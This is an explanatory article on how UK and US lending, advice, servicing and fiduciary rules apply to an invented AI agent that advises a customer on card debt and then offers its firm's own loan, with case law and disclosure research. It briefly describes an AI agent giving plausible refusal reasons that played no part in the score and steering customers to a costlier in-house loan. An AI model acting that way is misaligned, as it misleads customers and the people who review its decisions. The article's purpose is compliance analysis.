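The FCA's *CONC 5.2A Creditworthiness assessment* requires a UK lender to assess two risks separately before making a loan. One is the lender's risk that the customer will not pay on time, and the other is the customer's risk of being unable to pay without hardship (affordability). Someone who would keep up repayments by skipping meals might be a good risk for the lender and still fail the affordability test.

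The customer should be able to make the repayments without borrowing more, missing other payments they owe, or significantly harming their finances. The lender normally has to establish or estimate the customer's income and essential spending, and the customer's own statement of income is generally not enough. The lender may check less thoroughly when the loan is small relative to the customer's means.

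Suppose the firm in the example lends £9,000 over three years at an annual rate of 11%. The customer would pay about £292 a month and about £1,530 in total interest. If it is reasonably foreseeable that the customer's income will fall during the loan, and the fall could materially affect affordability, the lender must take reasonable steps to estimate the size of the fall. The lender must base its assessment on sufficient information, including what it already knows as well as what it collects, so the customer's remark about redundancies could affect the assessment.

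The lender can count savings or other assets, such as the £12,000 in the investment account, only if the customer has clearly indicated an intention to use them for repayment. It must then consider what the savings are for, whether they will be available and how using them would affect the customer.

A UK lender must also explain the agreement adequately before the customer signs, and the customer normally has 14 days to withdraw. If the lender later increases the loan significantly, it must assess the customer again.

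US federal law requires lenders to assess a borrower's ability to repay for mortgages and credit cards, but has no general requirement to do so for unsecured personal loans. The Truth in Lending Act requires lenders to disclose the cost of credit, and some states cap interest rates or require an affordability check. The same customer in the US could therefore receive the £9,000 loan after an assessment that focused on the lender's own risk.

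Under Regulation B, which implements the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses the application (an adverse action), it must send a notice that either gives the specific main reasons or tells the applicant that they can ask for them. Reasons such as "you didn't meet our internal standards" or "your score was too low" are too vague. If the lender relied on a credit report, it must also name the agency that supplied the report.

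The reasons given for a decision must be the ones that determined it. If a scoring system makes the decision and a language model explains it, the model can write a plausible reason that played no part in the score. The agent therefore needs the scoring system's reasons and should pass them on unchanged.

A lender can also refuse credit before anyone fills in a form. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender has treated an inquiry as an application if it evaluates the person's details, decides to decline and tells them so. An agent that reads a customer's balances during a general chat and writes "we wouldn't be able to lend to you at the moment" may have triggered the notice requirement.

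UK lenders have no general duty to give reasons for refusing credit. But they must tell a customer when information from a credit reference agency led to a refusal, and identify the agency. Data protection law also lets people contest significant decisions made entirely by software.

Both countries prohibit discrimination in lending, but they now differ on the scope of the ban. The US Act covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and receipt of public assistance. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, revised Regulation B. According to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), the revision states that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and adds restrictions on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The revision does not change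 the rules on reasons for refusal.

A practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but adversely affects a protected group, as the consumer organisation NCLC explains. A pricing model that charged more in certain postcodes could have that effect without using race as an input. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments on the proposed amendments and said most commenters opposed them.

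The new rule's effective date was 21 July 2026, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA. State law may still recognise disparate-impact claims. In the UK, the Equality Act 2010 still prohibits unjustified indirect discrimination, a similar concept. A firm that used one lending agent in both countries would be unwise to stop testing the agent's outcomes by group.

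The discouragement rule is particularly relevant to conversational lending because an agent can discourage someone before they apply, whereas a form is only used once they do. Even under the narrower rule, a firm has reason to review what its agent tells people who never apply.

### Servicer

UK servicing duties can begin before a customer misses a payment. The FCA's *CONC 7.3 Treatment of customers in or approaching arrears or in default* requires lenders and debt collectors to treat these customers with forbearance and due consideration. A customer counts as approaching arrears once they indicate that they may miss a payment, so the message at step 4 of the example, "I'm going to miss a payment", triggers this duty.

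Lenders must also watch for repayment difficulties that the customer has not mentioned. Credit Connect's *Early Arrears Management in Unsecured Lending* describes a duty to monitor repayment records and act when they show signs of difficulty. An agent that waits for the customer to write first would not meet this duty.

Forbearance can mean deferring a payment, accepting smaller payments for a while, or reducing interest. Any arrangement must take account of the customer's circumstances and be sustainable, so it should leave them enough money for rent, food, utilities and other priorities. Where appropriate, the firm should also tell the customer about free, impartial debt advice and refer them to it.

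The agent earlier proposed, "Pay half in August and we'll add the rest to the end." Under the FCA's guidance, a firm should normally let a customer make up an occasional missed payment within the original term. The firm can allow longer if it reasonably believes this is appropriate and has no reason to think the extra cost will cause difficulty. The agent therefore needs some information about the customer's situation before it offers even a small extension.

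If the half payment is part of a forbearance arrangement and the customer keeps to it, the firm must waive enough interest to stop the debt from growing. After four normal payments, interest on the example loan is about £71 a month. Half a payment is £146, so the debt still shrinks and this rule requires no waiver. If the customer could manage only £50, the firm would have to waive about £21 of that month's interest.

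The servicer must not pressure the customer to borrow or sell property to repay the debt. The FCA's guidance gives pressure to draw a lump sum from a pension as an example of a likely breach. An agent that kept bringing up the £12,000 investment account could also breach the rule. If the customer says they are developing a repayment plan, the firm must suspend active recovery for a reasonable period, generally 30 days if there is evidence that the intention is genuine.

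In the United States, the rules depend on the type of loan and who is collecting. Under Regulation X, a mortgage servicer that receives a written notice of an error generally has five business days to acknowledge it and 30 business days to investigate and respond. When a borrower falls behind, the servicer must try to speak to them by the 36th day of delinquency and write to them about possible help by the 45th. It generally cannot start foreclosure until the borrower is more than 120 days behind. Small servicers are exempt from some of these requirements.

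The firm in the example is collecting its own unsecured loan, so generally neither these deadlines nor the federal debt-collection statute applies to it. If the firm passed the debt to an outside collector after default, the collector would have to send details of the debt, allow 30 days to dispute it, and avoid harassment and false statements. Until then, a US customer is protected mainly by the contract, state law and the general federal ban on unfair practices.

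### Duties that apply across roles

The UK's Consumer Duty applies from the design of a product to the end of its life. Its main obligations are in the FCA's *PRIN 2A.2 Cross-cutting obligations*, which requires a firm to act in good faith towards retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and enable and support them to pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover products, price and value, customers' understanding and customer support.

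Good faith means honesty, fair and open dealing, and acting in line with customers' reasonable expectations. For example, a firm acts in bad faith if it does the same activity faster or better when the firm benefits, without an objective reason. A firm would struggle to justify an agent that raised a customer's monthly payment instantly but put requests to lower it in a week-long queue.

The Consumer Duty does not turn every firm into an adviser. The FCA states that good faith allows a firm to seek a profit and does not create a fiduciary duty where none existed. The Duty also does not require a firm to prevent all harm. For example, a firm need not compensate a customer for a fall in an investment's value if it reasonably believed that the customer understood and accepted that risk.

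The objective a firm can attribute to a customer depends partly on the firm's role. A firm that sells without advice can usually assume the customer wants to buy and use the product. An adviser can rely on the objectives the client has disclosed. But information that a firm must collect for a suitability or creditworthiness assessment is relevant to whether it should have known the customer wanted something else. If the customer said at step 1 that they wanted to be free of debt within a year, the firm would struggle to claim at step 3 that it thought they wanted a three-year loan.

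The closest US equivalent is the federal ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices in consumer finance. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. It is deceptive if it misleads or is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. Abusive practices include interfering with consumers' understanding of a product's terms and taking unreasonable advantage of their reasonable reliance on the company to act in their interests.

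The ban's reliance provision could matter to a firm whose agent gives friendly debt advice and then sells a loan. The ban covers lending, servicing and advice on managing debt. It largely leaves securities advice to the SEC, so the two halves of the customer's question at step 1 could fall under different federal regulators.

The US ban is narrower than the UK's Consumer Duty in that it only prohibits bad conduct, while the Duty also requires firms to take positive steps. For example, if a lender refuses a customer, the Duty may require firms to tell the customer about other ways to reach their objective. The US ban contains no general obligation of that kind.

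### The duties at each step of the example

The next table maps these duties onto the invented case. The Consumer Duty applies at every UK step.

| Step | UK duties that begin | Earlier UK duties still in force | US position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice on the card debt | Suitability for the fund; a full assessment and regard to best interests for the debt | None | Fiduciary duty for the fund if the firm is an investment adviser; ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices for the debt advice |
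| 2. Comparison and application | Disclosure of status and commission; consent to share details; "not unsuitable" check | Putting right known faults in the advice | No discrimination in referrals; state broker rules |
| 3. The firm's own loan | Creditworthiness assessment; explanation; no discrimination | Putting right known faults in the advice and comparison | No discrimination; disclosure of cost; notice of reasons if refused |
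| 4. A payment the customer will miss | Forbearance; sustainable arrangement; referral to free debt advice | Putting right harm caused at any earlier step | State law and the ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices |

The duties accumulate because each one depends on something the firm has done, and a later activity does not undo it. Some duties do lapse, such as the broker's duty to disclose an outside lender's commission before the customer signs with that lender, which ends once the customer chooses the firm's own loan. But if the firm had hidden that commission during the comparison, the customer would have made the choice on misleading information.

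A duty can also apply again later in the workflow. If the customer asks at step 4 whether to sell the rest of the fund, the firm needs a new suitability assessment before the agent recommends anything. The facts from step 1 are months old, and the customer has just revealed that their finances have worsened. The agent also has to avoid pressuring the customer to sell, because the firm still services a loan that the sale might repay.

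### Whether earlier advice must be corrected

Neither country's rules expressly cover a firm that gives advice and then offers its own loan in the same chat, so the general duties apply. How they apply depends on what was wrong with the advice and when the firm could have known.

If the agent properly recommended selling £9,000 of the fund but the customer preferred to borrow, the advice needs no correction. The firm can offer its loan if the affordability assessment allows it, but the agent must not imply that it recommended the loan. A short reminder that it recommended selling would be a sensible way to keep this clear to the customer.

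The case is different if the agent recommended keeping the fund and borrowing, assuming the customer could get a loan at 7%, which would cost about £970 in interest over three years. When the lending system sets the rate at 11%, the interest rises by over £550 and the comparison behind the advice no longer holds. The firm has both figures and knows the customer is about to act on the old one.

In the UK the firm would probably have to revisit the advice before the customer signs. The FCA lists "updating investment advice" among the ways to reduce the risk of foreseeable harm, and says that harm can come from an omission as well as an act. The suitability guidance on linked loans also supports revisiting the advice. Offering the loan with the correct rate on the form would satisfy a disclosure rule, but would leave in place a recommendation the firm no longer had grounds to believe.

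Under the FCA's guidance, a firm involved with a product at one point in time, without an ongoing relationship, need not act on harm that becomes foreseeable only later. An adviser who saw a client once and heard nothing more could reasonably argue that the advice was a single event. That argument is weak for a firm that runs the customer's investment account, is still in the conversation and is about to become their lender.

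US law would probably reach a similar result for different reasons. An adviser's fiduciary duty applies to the whole advisory relationship, which does not obviously end between two messages, although an adviser who gave one-off advice usually has no duty to monitor it or update the client's profile. Even if the relationship had ended, selling the loan while leaving the customer with a figure the firm knew was wrong could be deceptive. A securities broker's duty is tied more closely to the moment of recommendation, so the argument against a broker would rest mainly on deception.

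The advice can matter again if the customer struggles to repay the loan. Under the Consumer Duty, a firm that learns from any source that its acts or omissions caused customers foreseeable harm must take appropriate action, including redress where appropriate. If the customer mentioned the redundancies at step 1 and the agent still recommended borrowing, the message at step 4 may be a sign that the advice was unsuitable. If the job loss came without warning, the advice may have been suitable, and the firm would then owe forbearance on the loan but not compensation for the recommendation.

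## When the duties conflict

A firm can often meet the duties of several roles at once, but the duties conflict when the best answer for the customer in one role costs the firm money in another. In the invented example, this can happen as soon as the agent compares loans.

### A difference of £417

Suppose that at step 2 the agent finds an outside lender that would lend the customer £9,000 over 36 months at 9.9% APR (annual percentage rate). The firm's own lending arm would this time charge 12.9%. The UK APR is a compound rate, so the monthly rate *i* is the twelfth root of (1 + APR), minus 1. If *P* is the amount borrowed and *n* the number of months, the monthly payment *M* is:

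*M = P × i ÷ (1 − (1 + i)⁻ⁿ)*

At 9.9%, *i* is about 0.790% and the payment is £288.20. At 12.9%, *i* is about 1.016% and the payment is £299.77. The gap is £11.57 a month, or about £417 over the term, assuming neither lender charges a fee.

| Option | Total repaid | Interest | What the firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell £9,000 of the fund | Nothing | Nothing | No lending income, and perhaps lower fees on a smaller investment account |
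| Outside loan at 9.9% | £10,375.20 | £1,375.20 | Any commission the outside lender pays |
| Firm's own loan at 12.9% | £10,791.72 | £1,791.72 | The interest, less funding costs and bad debts |

Selling the fund also means the customer gives up any growth on the £9,000. But keeping it and taking the cheaper loan would leave the customer better off only if the fund earned more than 9.9% a year after charges and tax, which few advisers would count on over three years.

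The firm probably earns most from the option that costs the customer most. A large enough commission from the outside lender could make the firm prefer that lender's loan, but the firm would still have a reason to favour borrowing over selling.

### The no-conflict and no-profit rules

Fiduciary law deals with this kind of problem through two strict rules, which the UK Supreme Court restated in *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Ltd* (2025). Under the no-conflict rule, a fiduciary must not put itself in a position where its own interest and the client's might conflict. Under the no-profit rule, it must not take a personal benefit from its position. A client can permit such a conflict or benefit only by giving informed consent, which requires the fiduciary to disclose all the material facts.

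If the firm were a fiduciary when it compared the loans, a partial disclosure such as "we may receive a commission" would not protect it. It would have to tell the customer at least that it was also a lender, that it stood to earn more from its own loan and that it had found a cheaper one.

A firm can be a fiduciary in some of its activities and not in others, so the court looks at each transaction or group of transactions. The test is objective, so a firm can take on the duty without thinking about it if its conduct amounts to an undertaking to act only for the other person. An AI agent that tells customers "I only work for you" could create evidence against the firm, even if nobody there had approved the sentence.

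### Avoid the conflict, obtain consent or limit the duty

A firm can lawfully respond to a conflict in three ways. It can avoid the conflict, for example by not lending to people it advises. It can get the client's informed consent. Or it can agree at the outset to a narrower duty that the conduct would not breach.

In *North and South Trust Co v Berkeley* (1971), insurance brokers did none of these. They acted for a policyholder who had made a claim, then accepted instructions from the insurers to obtain a report on that claim. The brokers refused to give the policyholder the report. The judge held that they had breached their duty to the policyholder. They should have declined the insurers' instructions unless the policyholder agreed to them.

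The Privy Council's *Kelly v. Cooper* (1993), decided in October 1992 on appeal from Bermuda, shows that a contract can limit the duty even if the limit is unwritten. Mr Kelly had hired estate agents to sell his house, and they were also selling the house next door for Mr Brant. In April 1985 Ross Perot viewed both, agreed to buy Brant's for $2 million and offered $2.5 million for Kelly's. Kelly accepted without knowing about the other purchase. That information could have helped him bargain, because a buyer who wants two adjoining houses may pay extra for the second.

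The trial judge awarded Kelly $200,000. The Privy Council agreed that the information was material but held that the estate agents had done nothing wrong. Kelly knew that they acted for competing sellers and would receive confidential information from each. His contract therefore contained an implied term that they could act for other sellers, keep each seller's information confidential and earn commission on both sales.

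Arguing by analogy that everyone knows a finance app earns money from several sides would not justify hiding the cheaper 9.9% loan, though it would help to explain why the firm may take commission. The agent in the example found that loan while working for the customer, whereas the estate agents learned of Perot's interest in the neighbouring house while working for Brant. The Privy Council distinguished earlier cases in which estate agents had withheld information from a client after learning it while working for that client.

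Large institutions write the limit into the contract. In the best-known case, Toll Holdings had retained Citigroup to advise on a takeover of Patrick Corporation, and on 19 August 2005 Citigroup traded Patrick shares on its own account (Federal Court of Australia, 2006). The securities regulator sued, arguing that an adviser could not trade for its own benefit in shares of its client's takeover target without the client's informed consent.

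Toll's engagement letter hired Citigroup as an independent contractor and "not in any other capacity including as a fiduciary" (quoted in Varma, 2007). In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Citigroup Global Markets Australia Pty Limited* (2007), the Federal Court of Australia held that this clause was effective. A firm needs informed consent to depart from a fiduciary duty it already owes, but Toll and Citigroup had agreed from the start that Citigroup would owe none. Ian Ramsay, a law professor, told Reuters (2007) that without the letter there might have been a fiduciary relationship.

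Solicitors Journal's *Contracting out conflict* notes that the decision does not bind English courts, though it may influence them. The decision would help a firm serving consumers much less than it helped Citigroup, because Toll was a large company that could negotiate its own terms. FCA rules also prevent an investment firm from excluding its regulatory duties to a client, and UK consumer law lets courts disregard unfair terms. In the United States, an adviser cannot contract out of its fiduciary duty entirely.

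The FCA also has a general principle that firms must manage conflicts fairly. Its rules for investment business make disclosure a last resort, for when a firm's other arrangements cannot prevent the risk of harm. Before relying on disclosure, a firm should therefore consider changing how it pays staff or how its software ranks loans, or stopping offers of its own loans to advised customers.

### Car dealers as sellers and credit brokers

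The Supreme Court's August 2025 judgment concerned car dealers who had two roles in one conversation, selling cars and arranging finance. In each case a customer chose a car and the dealer arranged hire purchase, a form of credit in which the customer pays in instalments and owns the car at the end. The lender paid the dealer a commission that the customer knew little or nothing about. The customers claimed that the dealer owed them a fiduciary duty when arranging the finance, which would have made the commission a secret profit and a bribe.

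The Court of Appeal had agreed with them, but the UK Supreme Court did not. It held that the dealer was a seller throughout, with an obvious interest in completing the sale. The dealer arranged the loan as part of selling the car and never undertook to put its own interests aside. A promise to look for the most suitable finance was not such an undertaking, and the customer's trust in the dealer or dependence on it did not create the duty.

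The customers' lawyer argued that the dealer and customer were opponents while they negotiated the price, but that once they had agreed it, they were on the same side against the lender and the dealer owed the customer loyalty. The court rejected this two-stage analysis because a customer who needed credit could not buy the car until the finance was also acceptable. If it was not, the parties might have to renegotiate the price, so the dealer's interest as seller lasted until the whole transaction was complete.

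This reasoning helps a firm whose agent only sells the firm's own loans. It is less helpful to the firm in the example, which began by answering a question about what the customer should do with their money. The court distinguished the dealers from brokers who provide credit broking as a separate service, and accepted that the result might differ for a service that only someone who sets their own interests aside can sensibly provide. Advice on whether to borrow at all is plausibly such a service. The customer could also use the rejection of the two-stage analysis against the firm, because a court that won't divide a negotiation into stages to help the customer may be reluctant to do so to help the firm.

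The UK Supreme Court also found it hard to infer a promise of loyalty where one side knows or can see that the other has a financial interest in the deal. Car buyers know that dealers want to sell cars, but a customer who asks a bank's assistant about card debt may not realise that the bank hopes to lend them the money to repay it.

One of the customers, Marcus Johnson, still won under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which lets a court rewrite a credit agreement if the relationship between lender and borrower is unfair. Johnson had borrowed £6,399 in 2017 to buy a used Suzuki, and the lender had paid the dealer £1,650.95, about 26% of the amount he borrowed and 55% of the total charge for credit.

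The dealer had also given Johnson a document that listed 22 lenders and presented his loan as the one that best met his needs, but the dealer had to offer every customer to one lender first. The UK Supreme Court found the relationship unfair, mainly because of the size of the commission, the failure to disclose it and the concealed tie. It ordered the lender to pay him the amount of the commission with interest.

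This may be the more important half of the judgment for a firm that deploys an agent. A firm can escape fiduciary liability and still lose because its comparison was misleading. An agent would repeat the dealer's mistake if it said "I've searched 22 lenders" but always ranked the firm's own loan first.

### The redress scheme

Many other customers had similar agreements, and the FCA (2026) decided that an industry-wide scheme would compensate them more quickly and cheaply than individual claims. According to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA Final Policy Introducing A Motor Finance Redress Scheme*, the FCA split it into two schemes, one for agreements made from April 2007 to March 2014 and one for agreements made from April 2014 to November 2024. It did this to stop a legal challenge over the older loans from delaying payments on the newer ones.

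The FCA estimates that 12.1 million agreements are eligible and that, if 75% of eligible customers take part, redress would total £7.5 billion and running costs £1.6 billion, according to CMS's *FCA Motor Finance Redress Scheme*. The average payment would be £829, according to *Car finance payouts pushed back to 2027* (Ingham, 2026).

Lenders do not yet have to pay. Three car-finance companies and a consumer group challenged the scheme, and the Upper Tribunal suspended parts of it on 2 July 2026. The hearing will run from 16 February to 3 March 2027, according to *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended* (Wraight, 2026). Lenders must meanwhile continue to identify affected agreements and gather data on commission. Law360's *Tribunal Ruling On FCA Car Finance Redress Adds Uncertainty* reports that the tribunal delayed the hearing to allow expert evidence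 and make the FCA explain its calculations.

The FCA had already banned one of the practices, discretionary commission, in January 2021. Dealers could set the customer's interest rate and earned more for setting it higher. By banning the practice, the FCA removed that conflict rather than relying on customers to understand it.

### Changing hats in the United States

Many US firms register as both an investment adviser and a securities broker. Their staff may recommend a fund as an adviser in one account and as a broker in another, a practice often called "hat-switching". The role they act in can determine whether the firm must keep monitoring the account.

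A firm registered as both a broker and an adviser must disclose the capacity in which it is acting. Under Regulation Best Interest, a broker must tell a retail customer, before or at the time of a recommendation, that it is acting as a broker. The SEC expects a firm with both registrations to do more than give the customer its standard relationship summary, which describes both services without identifying which one the customer is receiving. As an adviser, the firm must explain at the start of the relationship when it will act in each capacity. A broker that is not also an adviser generally cannot call itself an adviser.

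When an adviser sells a client a security from its own holdings, the Investment Advisers Act requires it to disclose in writing the capacity in which it is acting and obtain the client's consent before completing each trade. A blanket notice given months earlier is not enough.

The SEC decides whether a firm acted as adviser or broker by considering the type of account, how the firm described it, how the customer paid and how clearly the firm explained its capacity. A firm therefore cannot choose the lighter duty by disclosure alone. For example, an agent that manages an account for an annual fee could not avoid the adviser's duty by adding "speaking as your broker" to one message.

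Neither role fits the loan. An adviser that recommends keeping the fund and borrowing from the firm must disclose its interest in the loan. But if the agent only offers the loan, no federal rule requires it to say that it is now acting as a lender. The SEC also considers it inadequate for an adviser to disclose that it "may" have a conflict when the conflict already exists, and the same criticism would apply to the notice Johnson received.

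For mortgages, Congress and federal regulators relied less on disclosure. Under Regulation Z, a loan originator must not steer a consumer towards a loan because that loan pays the originator more than others the originator could have offered, unless the loan is in the consumer's interest. A separate rule bars lenders from paying originators according to a loan's terms, such as its interest rate.

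An originator can protect itself against a steering claim by showing the consumer suitable options from a significant number of the lenders it regularly works with, normally at least three. For each type of loan that interests the consumer, the options must include:

- the loan with the lowest interest rate;
- the loan with the lowest rate that has no risky features, such as a prepayment penalty or interest-only payments;
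- the loan with the lowest total of origination fees and discount points, which are upfront charges that reduce the rate.

The originator must believe in good faith that the consumer is likely to qualify for each loan. These tests suit software because a program can check a list of loans against them before the agent writes anything.

A lender's employee who arranges the lender's own loan satisfies the anti-steering rule by complying with the rule on pay, and need not show competitors' loans. The anti-steering rule covers only mortgages, so a US firm could present its unsecured loan at 12.9% without showing the one at 9.9%, provided it did not mislead the customer.

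### What the agent has to tell the customer

The table applies the UK duties to the two loans. The messages are illustrations, and a real service would need more detail.

| Role | What the firm must convey | A message that would do so |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The course that suits the customer, and why | "I'd sell £9,000 of the fund, which avoids interest altogether. If you'd rather borrow, the outside loan costs about £417 less than ours." |
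| Broker | Which lenders it covers, its links to them and any relevant commission | "I compared three outside lenders with our own loan. The cheapest is 9.9%. That lender would pay us commission, which may affect what you pay." |
| Lender | The cost and terms of its own loan | "We can lend you £9,000 at 12.9% APR. You'd make 36 payments of £299.77 and repay £10,791.72." |

The lender's message is accurate but leaves out the most useful fact. A lender with no other role could properly send it, because lenders have no general duty to advertise their competitors. But the firm in the example has already advised the customer and searched the market. If the agent moved straight to the lender's message, the firm would be relying on the customer not knowing what it had found out for them. That would be hard to reconcile with the Consumer Duty's good faith requirement.

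The FCA rules that Johnson relied on also bar a broker from preferring one lender's products for its own gain rather than in the customer's best interests. An agent acting as broker could list the firm's loan first in its message if that loan were the cheapest or had some other advantage for the customer, but not because the firm earned more from it.

The firm could avoid comparing its own loan with an outside loan by not searching other lenders. It would then have to make clear that it offered only its own loan. That would resolve the conflict between the two loans, but the adviser would still have to tell the customer if selling the fund was better than borrowing.

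### Whether disclosure works

Most of these rules assume that customers who know about a conflict can protect themselves. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested that assumption with jars of coins. Estimators had to guess how much money was in a jar they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers, who examined the jar closely, sent them suggested figures. Some advisers earned more if the estimator guessed accurately, and others if the estimator guessed high. Only some of the estimators whose advisers profited from high guesses were told about that incentive.

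Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers with the conflict suggested about $20 on average when the conflict was hidden and about $24 when the estimator knew about it. Estimators who knew discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had inflated it, so their guesses were less accurate and the advisers earned more. The researchers suggested that advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and that disclosure made them feel freer to do so because the estimator had been warned.

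The same researchers found similar effects in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), which included estimates of house prices. But in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013), Ismayilov and Potters found that deceptive advice and mistrust were about equally common with and without disclosure. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and more of them avoided one when they would have to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore be more effective at discouraging firms from taking on conflicts than at warning customers about them.

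How a customer receives the disclosure also matters. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would suggest that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure fell when a third party made the disclosure, when people decided in private or when they could change their minds later. An app could provide all of these conditions, for example by showing the conflict on a separate screen and keeping the offer open overnight.

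These results may not transfer directly to software. A customer may feel less embarrassed about refusing a program than a person, and a language model does not necessarily exaggerate for the reasons a person does. However, experiments on models with conflicting incentives give grounds for concern. The firm's staff also still choose the instructions and the ranking, and they could come to feel that a disclosure at the start of the chat justifies selling more aggressively later in it.

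A mortgage study comes closer to the £417 problem. In *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition* (2004), Lacko and Pappalardo of the US Federal Trade Commission showed pairs of loans to more than 500 recent mortgage customers. When the paperwork disclosed a broker's commission, more people chose the costlier loan, because they focused on the commission instead of the total cost. Lenders that dealt directly with customers had no equivalent payment to disclose, so the disclosure turned people away from brokers even when the broker's loan was cheaper.

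The agent in the example could easily cause the same mistake. It must disclose that the outside lender pays commission on its 9.9% loan, but the firm need not disclose the profit margin on its own 12.9% loan. A customer who dislikes commission might choose the firm's loan and pay £417 more. Showing the total cost of both loans beside the disclosure would make that less likely.

Customers may also never read the documents they receive. Johnson told the court that the dealer had handed him a mass of paperwork and that he had felt rushed. The UK Supreme Court counted his failure to read it against him, but doubted how far a lender could expect an unsophisticated customer to read and understand such documents.

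In the Mills Review's survey, about 26% of UK adults trusted general-purpose AI tools for financial advice. The review also reports limited awareness that people who rely on these tools have no formal route to redress. The survey did not test whether customers of a licensed firm can tell an adviser's message from a lender's, but people who do not know whether they have any protection seem unlikely to notice when its terms change partway through a chat. A label such as "I'm now acting as a lender" would therefore need a plain explanation of which protections the customer has lost.

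### Making the agent a fiduciary throughout

If customers cannot follow changes of role, the law could hold the agent's owner to one standard in every role. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes a similar standard for conversational AI in general. The system would have to act in the user's best interests, disclose or eliminate conflicts, and protect what users confide in it. If a conflict were serious enough, the system could refuse to answer and explain why.

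Erickson argues that because companies build conversational systems that seem attentive and knowledgeable, and people treat these systems as advisers, the companies should accept an adviser's responsibilities. The argument is strongest in a workflow like the invented one, where the customer seems to be talking to a single helper with one memory and manner. If a single duty applied throughout, the customer would not need to notice when the helper stopped being on their side, and the firm would gain nothing by arguing about which role a message belonged to.

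In finance, a licensed firm already owes the duties, so there is little force in the possible objection that software is a tool and nobody expects loyalty from a tool. Erickson's reply to that objection is that a tool such as a hammer does not give personal guidance on every part of someone's life, and that the duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy the system.

Another objection is that the duty would be too burdensome. Erickson responds that doctors and lawyers manage under similar duties. The comparison supports a fiduciary duty for advice but is weaker for lending. Lawyers do not normally earn a living by lending to clients at a profit, whereas a lender has to set a price and a servicer has to collect payments. Under the no-conflict rule, the firm would need a customer's informed consent for every loan and perhaps for every demand for payment.

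A supporter could answer that this is the purpose of the proposal. The firm could still lend at 12.9% if the customer knew about the 9.9% loan and preferred the firm's, perhaps because it paid out faster or had more flexible terms. If hardly anyone agreed after hearing the comparison, the firm's lending had depended on customers not knowing about the cheaper loan. This answer is persuasive for offering a loan, but not for collecting it. A firm that wants its money back cannot act solely for the borrower, and borrowers would be worse off if it pretended to. Forbearance rules protect them without requiring the firm to act solely on their behalf.

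A duty of loyalty could also become paternalistic, because a customer may want to keep the fund for reasons an adviser finds unconvincing. Erickson would have the system warn people about risks but leave most decisions to them, and accepts that it is hard to say where a warning becomes a refusal. Financial law already distinguishes the two, since an adviser can decline to recommend the loan and the firm can still lend if the customer insists and can afford it.

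Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, raised a different problem with an earlier proposal to make online platforms fiduciaries. Directors must serve the company and its shareholders, so a platform that profits from exploiting its users cannot easily be loyal to both shareholders and users. Advisory companies also have shareholders, and the law still requires them to put clients first when giving advice. But they can earn their fees without harming clients, so the difficulty is greatest where a firm profits mainly from the product it recommends.

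In the UK, the proposal would also need either a new statute imposing the duty or a firm that voluntarily undertakes it in its terms. Erickson derives the duty from the trust that human-like design invites, whereas the Supreme Court requires an undertaking of loyalty and treats trust as a result of that undertaking.

A narrower duty would fit the four roles better. The firm would be a fiduciary whenever its agent advised or compared loans, and the duty would also cover any loan that followed from the advice. The firm's lending arm could make an offer, but the agent would have to present it the same way as a competitor's and disclose the £417 difference and the firm's conflict of interest. Once the customer had borrowed, the servicer would owe them forbearance rather than loyalty, and the agent would have to make clear that it was now collecting for the lender. The firm would still have an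 incentive to favour its own loan, so someone would have to check how the agent ranked and described the options.

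## Which company answers for the agent

The firm in the invented example owns the app, gives the advice, makes the loan and collects the payments. Often several companies share that work. In embedded finance, a shop or app offers, under its own name, financial products that a licensed firm provides. An AI agent usually adds another company, the supplier of the language model.

### Five companies behind one chat

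Suppose the customer with £9,000 of card debt has the same conversation in a supermarket's app.

| Company | Its part | Its likely answer to a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | Puts its brand on the app | "We only introduced you." |
| Licensed finance firm | Runs the agent, advises and compares loans | "We didn't make the loan." |
| Bank | Funds the loan and signs the agreement | "We never saw the advice." |
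| Servicing company | Takes payments and handles arrears | "We follow the bank's instructions." |
| Model supplier | Rents out the language model | "We sell software." |

All five answers could be true, and the customer would still have lost money.

In the UK, the supermarket might be an appointed representative, a company that needs no licence of its own because a licensed firm (its principal) accepts responsibility for specified business. The principal's liability depends on what it accepted. In *Anderson v Sense Network* (2019), an appointed representative that gave financial advice also ran a Ponzi scheme. The Court of Appeal held that the principal did not have to compensate the investors, because it had accepted responsibility only for advice on certain products and the scheme was a different business. If the supermarket's agreement covered only introductions to lenders, and its AI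 agent recommended that customers sell share funds, the principal could try the same defence.

### Who made the loan

In the United States, the main disputes about such chains are over which company is the "true lender". Federal law lets a state-chartered, insured bank charge borrowers in other states the interest its home state permits. A technology company has no such right, so it may arrange for a bank to make the loans and then buy most of each loan from the bank. If a court decides that the technology company is the true lender, the borrower's state can apply its interest cap.

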